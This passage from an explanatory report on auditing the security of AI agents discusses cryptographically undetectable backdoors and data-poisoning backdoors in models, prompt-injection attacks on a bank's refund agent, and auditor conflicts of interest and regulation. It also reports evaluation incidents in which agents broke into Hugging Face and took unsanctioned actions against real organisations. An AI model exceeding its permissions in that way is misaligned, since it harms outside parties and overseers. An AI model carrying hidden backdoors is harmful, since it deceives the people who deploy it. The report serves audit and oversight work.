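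2. If there is no valid signature, the model gives its honest answer.
3. If there is one, the model gives whatever answer the company has chosen.
4. The company uses its private key to work out the right details for each paying applicant.

A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to catch the model misbehaving. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible for a good signature scheme, even if the tester has already seen several doctored applications. Accuracy tests wouldn't help either, because the model behaves normally on every application the tester can find.

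This method can work on any model, but the proof covers only testers who can do no more than query the model. Someone who could examine the model's structure might notice the added check.

The other method hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and all the training data, but the paper proves this only for two simple kinds of model. One kind, called random Fourier features, calculates many randomly chosen functions of the input and learns how much weight to give each. The dishonest company follows the agreed procedure with the agreed data and cheats only by drawing random numbers that contain a secret pattern. Telling these apart from properly drawn random numbers would mean solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This is believed to be infeasible because an efficient solution would also solve certain hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points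 in many dimensions). The proof for the other kind, a network with a single hidden layer, relies on a different assumption about how hard it is to find hidden patterns in noisy data.

The bank's language model is neither of these kinds. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to much more general models, but only if the developer's normal last step is to scramble the finished model so that nobody can see how it works. If the bank insisted on receiving an unscrambled model, the proof wouldn't apply, but the bank still couldn't conclude that the model had no backdoor.

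Attackers who can only poison training data are also limited in what they can achieve. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can teach the model a trigger only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the model learns to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The model can't learn a trigger that is too complicated for anyone to learn from examples. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and remained impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

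Kaneko's argument assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. The bank wouldn't have any before an attack, so the result doesn't give it a way to discover that the backdoor exists. After an attack, the bank could use the fraudulent emails to work out what else would trigger the same behaviour, which would be better than blocking those emails one at a time.

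Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it if the correct answers to the task have certain mathematical properties. There is no obvious reason to expect those properties in decisions about customer complaints. The 2022 paper found problems with each of the simpler remedies it considered. A backdoor based on signatures can survive further training. Adding random noise to inputs can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Checking that the supplier trained the model correctly would have to include verifying the source of the random numbers used in training.

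These proofs show that backdoors of this kind are possible, but not that any supplier has used one. A bank still has to trust whoever trained the model, because testing can't rule out such a backdoor.

### What auditors learn from different kinds of access

An auditor's conclusions also depend on what the supplier lets them see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish access to a system's outputs, to its inner workings, and to information about how its makers built and deployed it.

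| Access | What the auditor can do | What it might reveal about the bank's agent | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries alone ("black-box") | Send inputs and read the outputs | An email that produces a wrongful refund | Whether the model resisted an attack or a filter happened to catch it |
| Inside access ("white-box") | Examine the weights and internal calculations, and retrain the model | Harmful behaviour that returns after a little retraining | Where the training data came from and what permissions the bank granted |
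| Development and deployment records ("outside-the-box") | Read code, data, documents and internal test results | An earlier test failure that the supplier never fixed | How the agent responds to emails that nobody has tried |

An auditor who can send emails only to the complete system may not be able to tell whether a good result depends entirely on a filter, which the bank might later change or remove. A supplier that knows the test questions could also correct the agent's answers to them without fixing the underlying weakness.

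In early 2024, when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, the publicly known outside audits of the leading private models had relied on queries and limited documents. Some companies preferred limited access. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and argue that auditors who can use a model's internal calculations find failures more efficiently and can try more kinds of attack.

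For language models, later evidence supports only part of that argument. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks guided by a model's internal calculations were still unreliable, and generally recommended methods that work directly with text. Human testers with limited information did better than the automated search. But knowing how a defence was designed clearly helped, as it did against MELON. An auditor of the bank's agent might therefore learn more from the supplier's design documents than from billions of weights.

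Inside access is more valuable for other questions. An auditor can retrain a copy of the model to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only made the model less likely to use it. The auditor may also be able to find out why an attack worked by examining the model's internal calculations, which helps the developer defend against more than the one email that exposed the weakness.

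Developers reasonably worry that auditors could leak a model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run whatever analysis they want on the developer's machines without being able to copy the model. Secure rooms and legal agreements could reduce the risk further. A small supplier that rents its model from another company, and has never had access to the weights, may be unable to make these arrangements.

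The bank can share its own permission list, refund code and tool logs without the supplier's consent. An auditor who has these and can also send test emails can check whether a dangerous request reached the refund tool, and what the tool did with it. The audit report should describe the auditor's access, because a finding of no serious weaknesses is much weaker evidence if the auditor could only read the agent's replies.

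### When the test itself causes harm

Security testers sometimes need an agent to behave dangerously, and they can lose control of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. The agents also reached systems belonging to other outside parties.

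OpenAI had a chance to intervene earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the source until 20 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

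Government testers have had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In August 2026, AISI reported giving seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and says that no real-world harm was thought to have resulted.

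AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block malicious behaviour, so the 8% figure for runs with unauthorised actions is not an estimate of how often these models misbehave for ordinary customers. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them.

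On 12 November, the Australian government published guidance on the subject, *Securing AI testing environments*. It is for organisations that test AI models' cyber abilities or prepare to use AI in cyber defence, especially if the agents can run code or reach networks, or if the testers have turned off some of the model's safeguards. It doesn't cover agents in everyday use. The main recommendations are to:

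- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- give agents limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke;
- rehearse emergency shutdowns and make sure that operators can isolate the system;
- fix weaknesses and apply the lessons of earlier incidents to later tests.

The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards to contain an agent. That is especially sensible when the test is meant to check whether those safeguards work. A shutdown procedure wouldn't have been enough in OpenAI's case, because the staff who saw the June warning chose not to stop the evaluation. Testers also need to decide beforehand which warnings require them to stop.

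Stricter containment can make a test less realistic. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and without it the test might underestimate what the models can do. The choice is easier for the bank because its agent needs only an inbox, some accounts and a refund tool. Testers can build convincing fake versions of all three without connecting the agent to real customers or payment systems.

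## Conflicts of interest among tool makers, auditors and certifiers

Even a skilled auditor with full access to the bank's agent may have a conflict of interest. The agent's supplier may have chosen the auditor, may be paying for the audit, and may decide next year whether to hire the same firm again. Ties like these give the auditor a reason to write a favorable report, though they don't show that the report is wrong.

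### How a tie can bend a result

If suppliers pick their own auditors, auditors that fail products will tend to lose business to those that pass them, even if every auditor describes its work truthfully. Suppose one hostile email in 100 fools an AI agent. An auditor who tries 300 independent emails has only a 5% chance of finding no successful attack, while one who tries 30 has a 74% chance and costs less.

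The supplier may also control whether the report is released. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing algorithms, points out that clients can share findings or keep them under a nondisclosure agreement. If each audit has a 70% chance of catching a flaw, a supplier that commissions three audits has about a 66% chance of getting at least one clean report to publish.

An audit firm that also sells advice may have to check its own work, for instance by reviewing refund limits that its consultants designed. It may also fear losing the consulting contract if its audit is harsh. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed.

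Brundage and colleagues present Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron is a poor example, because the fees it paid were under 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Andersen, though they mattered far more to the Houston office that did the audit. Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist, after EY had approved its accounts for years.

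Developers who write their own tests have a different advantage, since they know which attacks their product resists. The bias can be unintentional, because people tend to test for the attacks they had in mind when they built the defence. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked excellent in earlier tests, and nothing suggests that their makers had cheated. But a company that sells filters has little reason to look for a test that its filter fails.

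An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking any money from it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers give outsiders access voluntarily, so an evaluator who embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. Developers can also influence when an evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish, and some don't name the evaluators they used.

### The Gujarat experiment

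The strongest evidence that these arrangements change results comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with Gujarat's environmental regulator.

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the experiment hired private firms, which were supposed to measure pollution on three visits a year. The rules already included several common safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate that the regulator renewed every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

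But the plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 for a new system with four parts:

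- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

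Although the engineers had only a 20% chance of repeating any one visit, an auditor who made up the results of ten visits had an 89% chance that they would repeat at least one, if they selected visits independently.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a wide margin would have looked suspicious. The new system made false reports of compliance 23 percentage points less likely, a fall of about 80%.

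Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These same firms reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so the improvement can't have come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of control plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator sometimes had the worst offenders' electricity cut off. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few control plants with extreme readings account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

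Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the comparison between years wasn't randomised.

### How far the result transfers to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. But the basic arrangement is the same in AI, where the client usually picks the auditor and can choose not to rehire it. Their experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to who hires them, who pays them and who checks their work.

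Pollution is much easier to measure twice than an agent's security, though, because two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers. Teams that attack the bank's agent could honestly disagree, because one might think of an email that the other missed, or the agent might respond differently to the same email on another day. The second team would also have to choose its own attacks, because repeating the first auditor's 30 emails could confirm that the auditor had sent them but wouldn't show that 30 was too few.

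Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, and 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year. There is no agreed limit on how often a hostile email may succeed against an AI agent, and few firms are qualified to test for it. A similar reform would probably make AI audits more honest, but the 80% figure can't be used to predict by how much.

### What is known about AI auditors

No comparable experiment exists for AI. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), the closest thing to a census, catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. It found that without widely used standards or a clear understanding of audit practice, claims that a system has been audited are hard for outsiders to verify and may even make harm worse.

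*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) makes six recommendations, including compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly with accreditation. Compulsory audits would create work for many of the people in the catalogue. The study describes the field's problems well, but it wasn't designed to measure how often payment by a client changes an audit's result.

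Commercial pressure has probably grown since then. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standards-setting, share prices and venture capital.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A developer can also become involved in a test long before anyone runs it. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2%. OpenAI's support for the benchmark also became public on 20 December, in the fifth version of Epoch AI's paper.

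According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a private set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to announce OpenAI's involvement.

The Decoder reported that a contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, claimed the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. In a reply, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who was paying. Epoch AI later said it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements could be true if the contract barred Epoch AI only from naming the company. Besiroglu also said Epoch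 AI had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but wouldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested the model on problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Companies that didn't have the problems couldn't do this.

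The same arrangement would be more troubling in a security test, because a supplier that kept a copy of the hostile emails could correct the agent's response to each one. Testing the agent on a private set of emails would help to reveal this, but a small set gives only a rough answer. With 50 problems, a model that can solve 25% of such problems will usually score between 13% and 37%, so a set that size would reveal a badly inflated score but could easily miss a slightly inflated one.

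### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for passing security audits, of faking much of the process. The accusations are not findings by a court or regulator. They mainly concern SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's security controls.

DeepDelver (2026), who writes as an employee of one of Delve's customers, alleges in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. DeepDelver also alleges that customers could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and could publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any of the work. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* says the evidence included 494 leaked SOC 2 reports.

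The low price resembles the Gujarat case. DeepDelver describes a quote that fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with certification under the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) added at no extra cost. Even if the whole $6,000 paid for the penetration test, the rate would be $30 an hour. A low price is a good reason to ask what work the auditor did, though it doesn't prove fraud, since companies sometimes sell at a loss to win customers.

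DeepDelver says that Delve denied the claims when customers asked about them, and blamed jealous competitors. Captain Compliance reports that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, but its departure doesn't establish what happened in the audits.

Identical wording across reports does not by itself show that auditors failed to work independently, because auditors commonly reuse standard text. Under the professional rules that DeepDelver cites, an auditor must design the tests, weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion independently. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence than the reports, because they should record which tests each auditor chose, when it examined the evidence, and whether it ever rejected a draft conclusion.

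DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent customers used one of two audit firms. If so, a firm that failed too many of those customers might stop receiving any from Delve. The same conflict of interest could arise at any company that prepares customers for an audit and also introduces them to the auditor, even if everyone involved is honest.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if such certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. The bank should therefore find out who audited its supplier and what they tested, since even a genuine SOC 2 report may not cover hostile emails.

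### Do assurance tools ask about these ties?

Most tools for assessing an AI system don't cover who paid for the assessment, though rules for assessors are more likely to. Two recent examples of such rules are AEF-1, the first standard from a forum that AI evaluation organisations set up in December 2025, and ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for bodies that certify organisations under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

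| Document | What it covers on independence | Does it address who pays the assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial OWASP checklist for agents | Nothing | No |
| EU's ALTAI checklist | Whether independent third parties can audit the system | No |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Assessment by outsiders, or by staff who weren't the system's front-line developers | No |
| EN 304 223 | A recommendation to use independent security testers | No |
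| OECD catalogue's submission form | The contributor's relation to the tool | No |
| AEF-1 | Disclosure of potential conflicts; pay must not depend on the results | Yes, including financial dependence |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Impartiality of the certifying body | Yes, through the general certification rules it builds on |

The bank could answer every question in ALTAI honestly without mentioning that its supplier had paid for the only security test. Kaye and Dixon's proposal that every tool carry a notice of who financed it would help, but the bank would also need to know who paid the person using the tool.

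AEF-1 also involves a conflict of interest, because founding members of the forum behind AEF-1, including METR and RAND, carry out evaluations and so helped write rules for themselves. This is common in young professions, and the rules still constrain evaluators more than having no rules would.

### Remedies and their costs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. If Epoch AI had disclosed OpenAI's funding in November 2024, mathematicians could have considered it when deciding whether to contribute, and readers would have known to ask for a private set of problems. But disclosure leaves the incentive in place. In Gujarat, everyone knew that the plants paid their auditors. The regulator, the auditors and the plants still all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

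Separating advice from auditing removes one conflict of interest. After Enron's collapse, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients. The general certification standard that ISO/IEC 42006 builds on similarly bars certifiers from selling advice on management systems. A client that wants both services then has to pay two firms to learn the same system, and the auditors, who know its faults best, can't be hired to redesign it. They can still report what they found and test the repairs.

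Assigning auditors and paying them from a shared fund, as the Gujarat experiment did, would address the most basic conflict of interest, which is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. Someone would have to run the fund, set fees high enough for proper work, and check that each auditor was competent. A random choice among all registered firms could send the bank one that had never tested an AI agent by attacking it, so the choice would have to be limited to qualified firms.

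The money could come from regulators, an industry levy, business customers or insurers. Brundage and colleagues see particular promise in insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, though an insurer has less reason to care about harms that its policy excludes. The paper recommends no single model because there is little evidence on how well each one works. It calls for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

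Repeat audits needn't be very expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of a leading AI developer costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, so repeating one audit in five at full price would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 to the cost of each. Developers might object more to giving a second team access to the same confidential material than to the price.

In accreditation, a recognised body checks whether a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006 gives accreditation bodies criteria for this check, which should make it harder for a firm with no knowledge of AI to sell certificates. But clients still choose and pay their certifiers, and the general standard describes this as a threat to impartiality.

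Gujarat's auditors were already certified, yet nearly three in ten audits falsely reported compliance. An accreditation scheme probably needs someone to repeat some of the audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that cheat. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with that power, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US companies since Sarbanes-Oxley. Those companies still hire their own auditors, however, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

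### The proposed assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditor had to take on trust. The levels are for companies that develop the most capable models. These might include the company behind the bank's agent, but not the bank. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | Independence rules | Estimated cost |
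|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | That the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Waiting periods for staff who change sides, revenue from varied clients, disclosed contract terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The developer doesn't pay the auditor; stricter financial disclosure | Several million dollars a year |
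| AAL-4 | Continuous | Very little, because the audit is designed to detect determined deception | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

The rule against developers paying their auditors applies only from AAL-3 upwards. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be by mid-year, but thought AAL-3 might not be ready until 2027 even with heavy investment. For now, a developer could meet the recommended level while choosing and paying its own auditor, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat. Assigned auditors and a shared fund don't depend on the technical advances that AAL-3 requires, so there is a good case for introducing them at the lower levels.

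Under other proposed rules, lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they audit, and the rest of the team should disclose any they hold. Audit firms should also avoid depending on one client for too much of their income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but auditors might struggle to meet it because there are so few leading AI developers. A firm that earned equal fees from each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, and had no other clients, would get 11% of its income from each.

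### Are there enough independent experts?

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the people best at the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most capable models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, had about 15 to 20. Many other experts used to work for the developers and still own shares in them, and shares in private companies can be hard to sell quickly. An independent auditor who doesn't know how to attack an agent could give the bank more false confidence than a skilled auditor who owns shares in the supplier.

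This is a strong argument for letting people with conflicts contribute, but a weaker one for letting them decide the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical job for an audit that someone else leads. For example, that person might write hostile emails for the bank's test while the lead auditor decides how many to send and what to report. The lead auditor would need enough expertise to notice if the emails were suspiciously weak.

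Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit if developers commissioned more audits. This interest is relevant to the paper's recommendation that auditing grow rapidly, but it is no reason to dismiss the estimate of how many experts there are, which rests largely on published staff numbers.

Developers themselves could end much of the shortage of access, because they decide who sees an unreleased model and on what terms. Government institutes can supply some testers who don't depend on developers' fees. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. But the institutes often rely on developers' cooperation for access.

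Any competent software security firm could check the refund limits, so the bank can insist on one with no ties to the supplier. Testing attacks on the model itself takes a rarer specialist, so the bank may have to accept an expert with some connection to the developer and pay a second team to try its own attacks.

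## What the gaps mean for regulators

The bank's regulator will usually read someone else's report to decide whether to act, and will rarely test the refund agent itself by attacking it. If nobody considered hostile emails when preparing that report, the regulator may not find out about the gap.

### From a law to a decision

A regulator relies on a chain of six links, and security can drop out at any of them.

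| Link | What it contributes | How security can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A duty, such as "appropriate" security | The law covers only fairness, or doesn't apply to this kind of system |
| Technical standard | Specific requirements that meet the duty | The requirements are too general for anyone to fail them |
| Tool | A way to check the requirements | The tool has no test for hostile emails |
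| Assessor | The work of checking | The assessor lacks the skill, access or independence to find the flaw |
| Report | A written result | Readers see "passed" but not the list of attacks |
| Decision | Approval, an investigation or no action | The regulator treats a narrow pass as proof that the whole system is secure |

A regulator can be misled about an AI system's security even if everyone involved does their job honestly. For example, lawmakers might require appropriate security, and a standards body might interpret this as protection against poisoned data. A company might then build a tool that tests for poisoning, and an auditor might run it correctly on a bank's AI agent. The audit report would accurately state that the agent had passed a security assessment, even though nobody had tested how it responds to malicious emails.

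### How much a pass is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the gaps matter. Suppose a regulator supervises 1,000 AI systems, and 300 of them have one serious security flaw each. An assurance tool covers 40% of these flaws, catches 80% of the ones it covers, and never raises a false alarm.

1. The tool covers the flaws in 120 of the 300 flawed systems.
2. It catches 80% of those, so 96 systems fail.
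3. The other 904 systems pass. Of these, 700 are sound and 204 have a serious flaw.

The chance that a system has a serious flaw after passing is 204/904, or about 23%. Before the test it was 30%.

In general, if p is the share of systems with a flaw, c the tool's coverage and s the share of covered flaws that it catches,

chance of a flaw after a pass = p(1 − cs) / (1 − pcs).

| Change to the example | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
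|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| The tool catches every flaw it covers | 20.5% |
| The tool covers 80% of the flaws | 13.4% |
| The tool covers all the flaws | 7.9% |
| Assessors report only half of the flaws they find | 26.5% |

Doubling the tool's coverage would help much more than perfecting its existing tests. To bring the figure down to 5%, the tool would have to catch about 88% of all serious flaws, including kinds it doesn't currently test for.

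A regulator learns far more from a failure than from a pass. In the example, all 96 systems that failed have a flaw. A regulator could sensibly use such a tool to choose which companies to investigate first, but not to decide which ones to leave alone.

Nobody knows the real values of c and s for most tools. The coverage scores from Nguyen and colleagues measure what frameworks discuss, not what an assessor using them would catch.

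### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main security requirements for AI systems are in Article 15, which applies only to high-risk systems. Some of these are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them (Annex I). Others have sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III). If the bank operated in the EU, a model that scored loan applicants would be high-risk. The refund agent probably wouldn't be, so Article 15 wouldn't cover it, even though anyone can email it.

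According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their makers must also deal with poisoned data and components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Prompt injection isn't named, but the general duty is broad enough to include it.

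Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats robustness against errors and faults separately from security against attackers. It requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention cybersecurity in that requirement. A developer could therefore have good test results for how its system handles spelling mistakes, but no comparable results for text designed to attack it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and a mismatch between the legal terms and those used in machine-learning research.

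### Who checks, and against what

Most makers of Annex III systems may assess their own systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, indicates that outside assessment bodies are currently relevant to only one type of Annex III system, biometrics. The maker of the loan-scoring model would therefore check its own product, keep the documents and declare compliance.

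For AI in regulated products, the maker follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law. Some of those laws allow self-assessment if the maker has applied harmonised standards, and the amended Act lets makers keep this option if they also apply standards that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Having high-risk AI in a product therefore doesn't by itself oblige the maker to hire an outside assessor. The Act requires any outside assessor to be independent of the maker, but this rule doesn't apply to the many systems that are assessed only by their makers.

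Self-assessment makes the technical standards especially important. If a maker follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the maker complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both deadlines. Only one standard, on quality management, was out by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

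The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. Public comment closed on 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body's catalogue entry (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The draft (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) is more promising than a list of principles because it has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack in Article 15. It also has clauses on adversarial testing, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and what counts as an acceptable result.

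A regulator should still be careful about what conformity with it would mean:

- The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its clause on threats to generative models takes up only about a page. The clauses on the other kinds of attack fill about 11.
- It leaves ordinary cybersecurity to other standards. A cap on refunds falls awkwardly between the two, because it is ordinary code that limits the damage from an attack on the model.
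- If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the maker may use a different one and justify the choice in its own documents.
- CEN-CENELEC offers no guarantee against all possible attacks.

The first edition may also contain known faults. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track for AI standards. If the public consultation produces a positive result, the organisations skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. If they use the fast track for prEN 18282, an attack that a reviewer reports as missing might not be added until the second edition.

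Outsiders can't easily check who wrote the draft. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. In its reply, the European Commission repeated that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It said its officials attend the committee's meetings and that it will assess each finished standard before listing it. But the Commission has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. A regulator would want to know whether the people who chose the tests also sell products that must pass them, though none of this shows that companies weakened the draft.

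The amended Act includes another route to compliance, which avoids duplicate paperwork. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the maker satisfies certain conditions in that law. According to the European Union, this applies only to the extent that the maker's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements, so a regulator should check that the declaration addresses attacks on the model as well as ordinary vulnerabilities.

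None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and set it at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They also confirmed that a maker that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A loan-scoring system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market untested against Article 15. Many systems may soon lose this exemption because companies update them so often, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to put off redesigns that would improve security.

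### US rules for the largest developers

The US has no general AI law like the EU's. The main recent state laws on AI security, and a voluntary agreement with the White House, concern the companies that train the most capable models. That group may include the company behind the bank's agent, but it doesn't include the bank.

| Regime | Status | Is security in scope? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
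| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, mainly the protection of model weights | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Broadly as in California | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Depends on minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

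SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. This is useful, but a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that follows instructions in hostile emails. The developer also writes the framework, so it largely decides what the state can hold it to.

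California and New York require no audit, so they have little need to define who counts as an independent auditor. California does ask developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, so readers can see when a developer used none.

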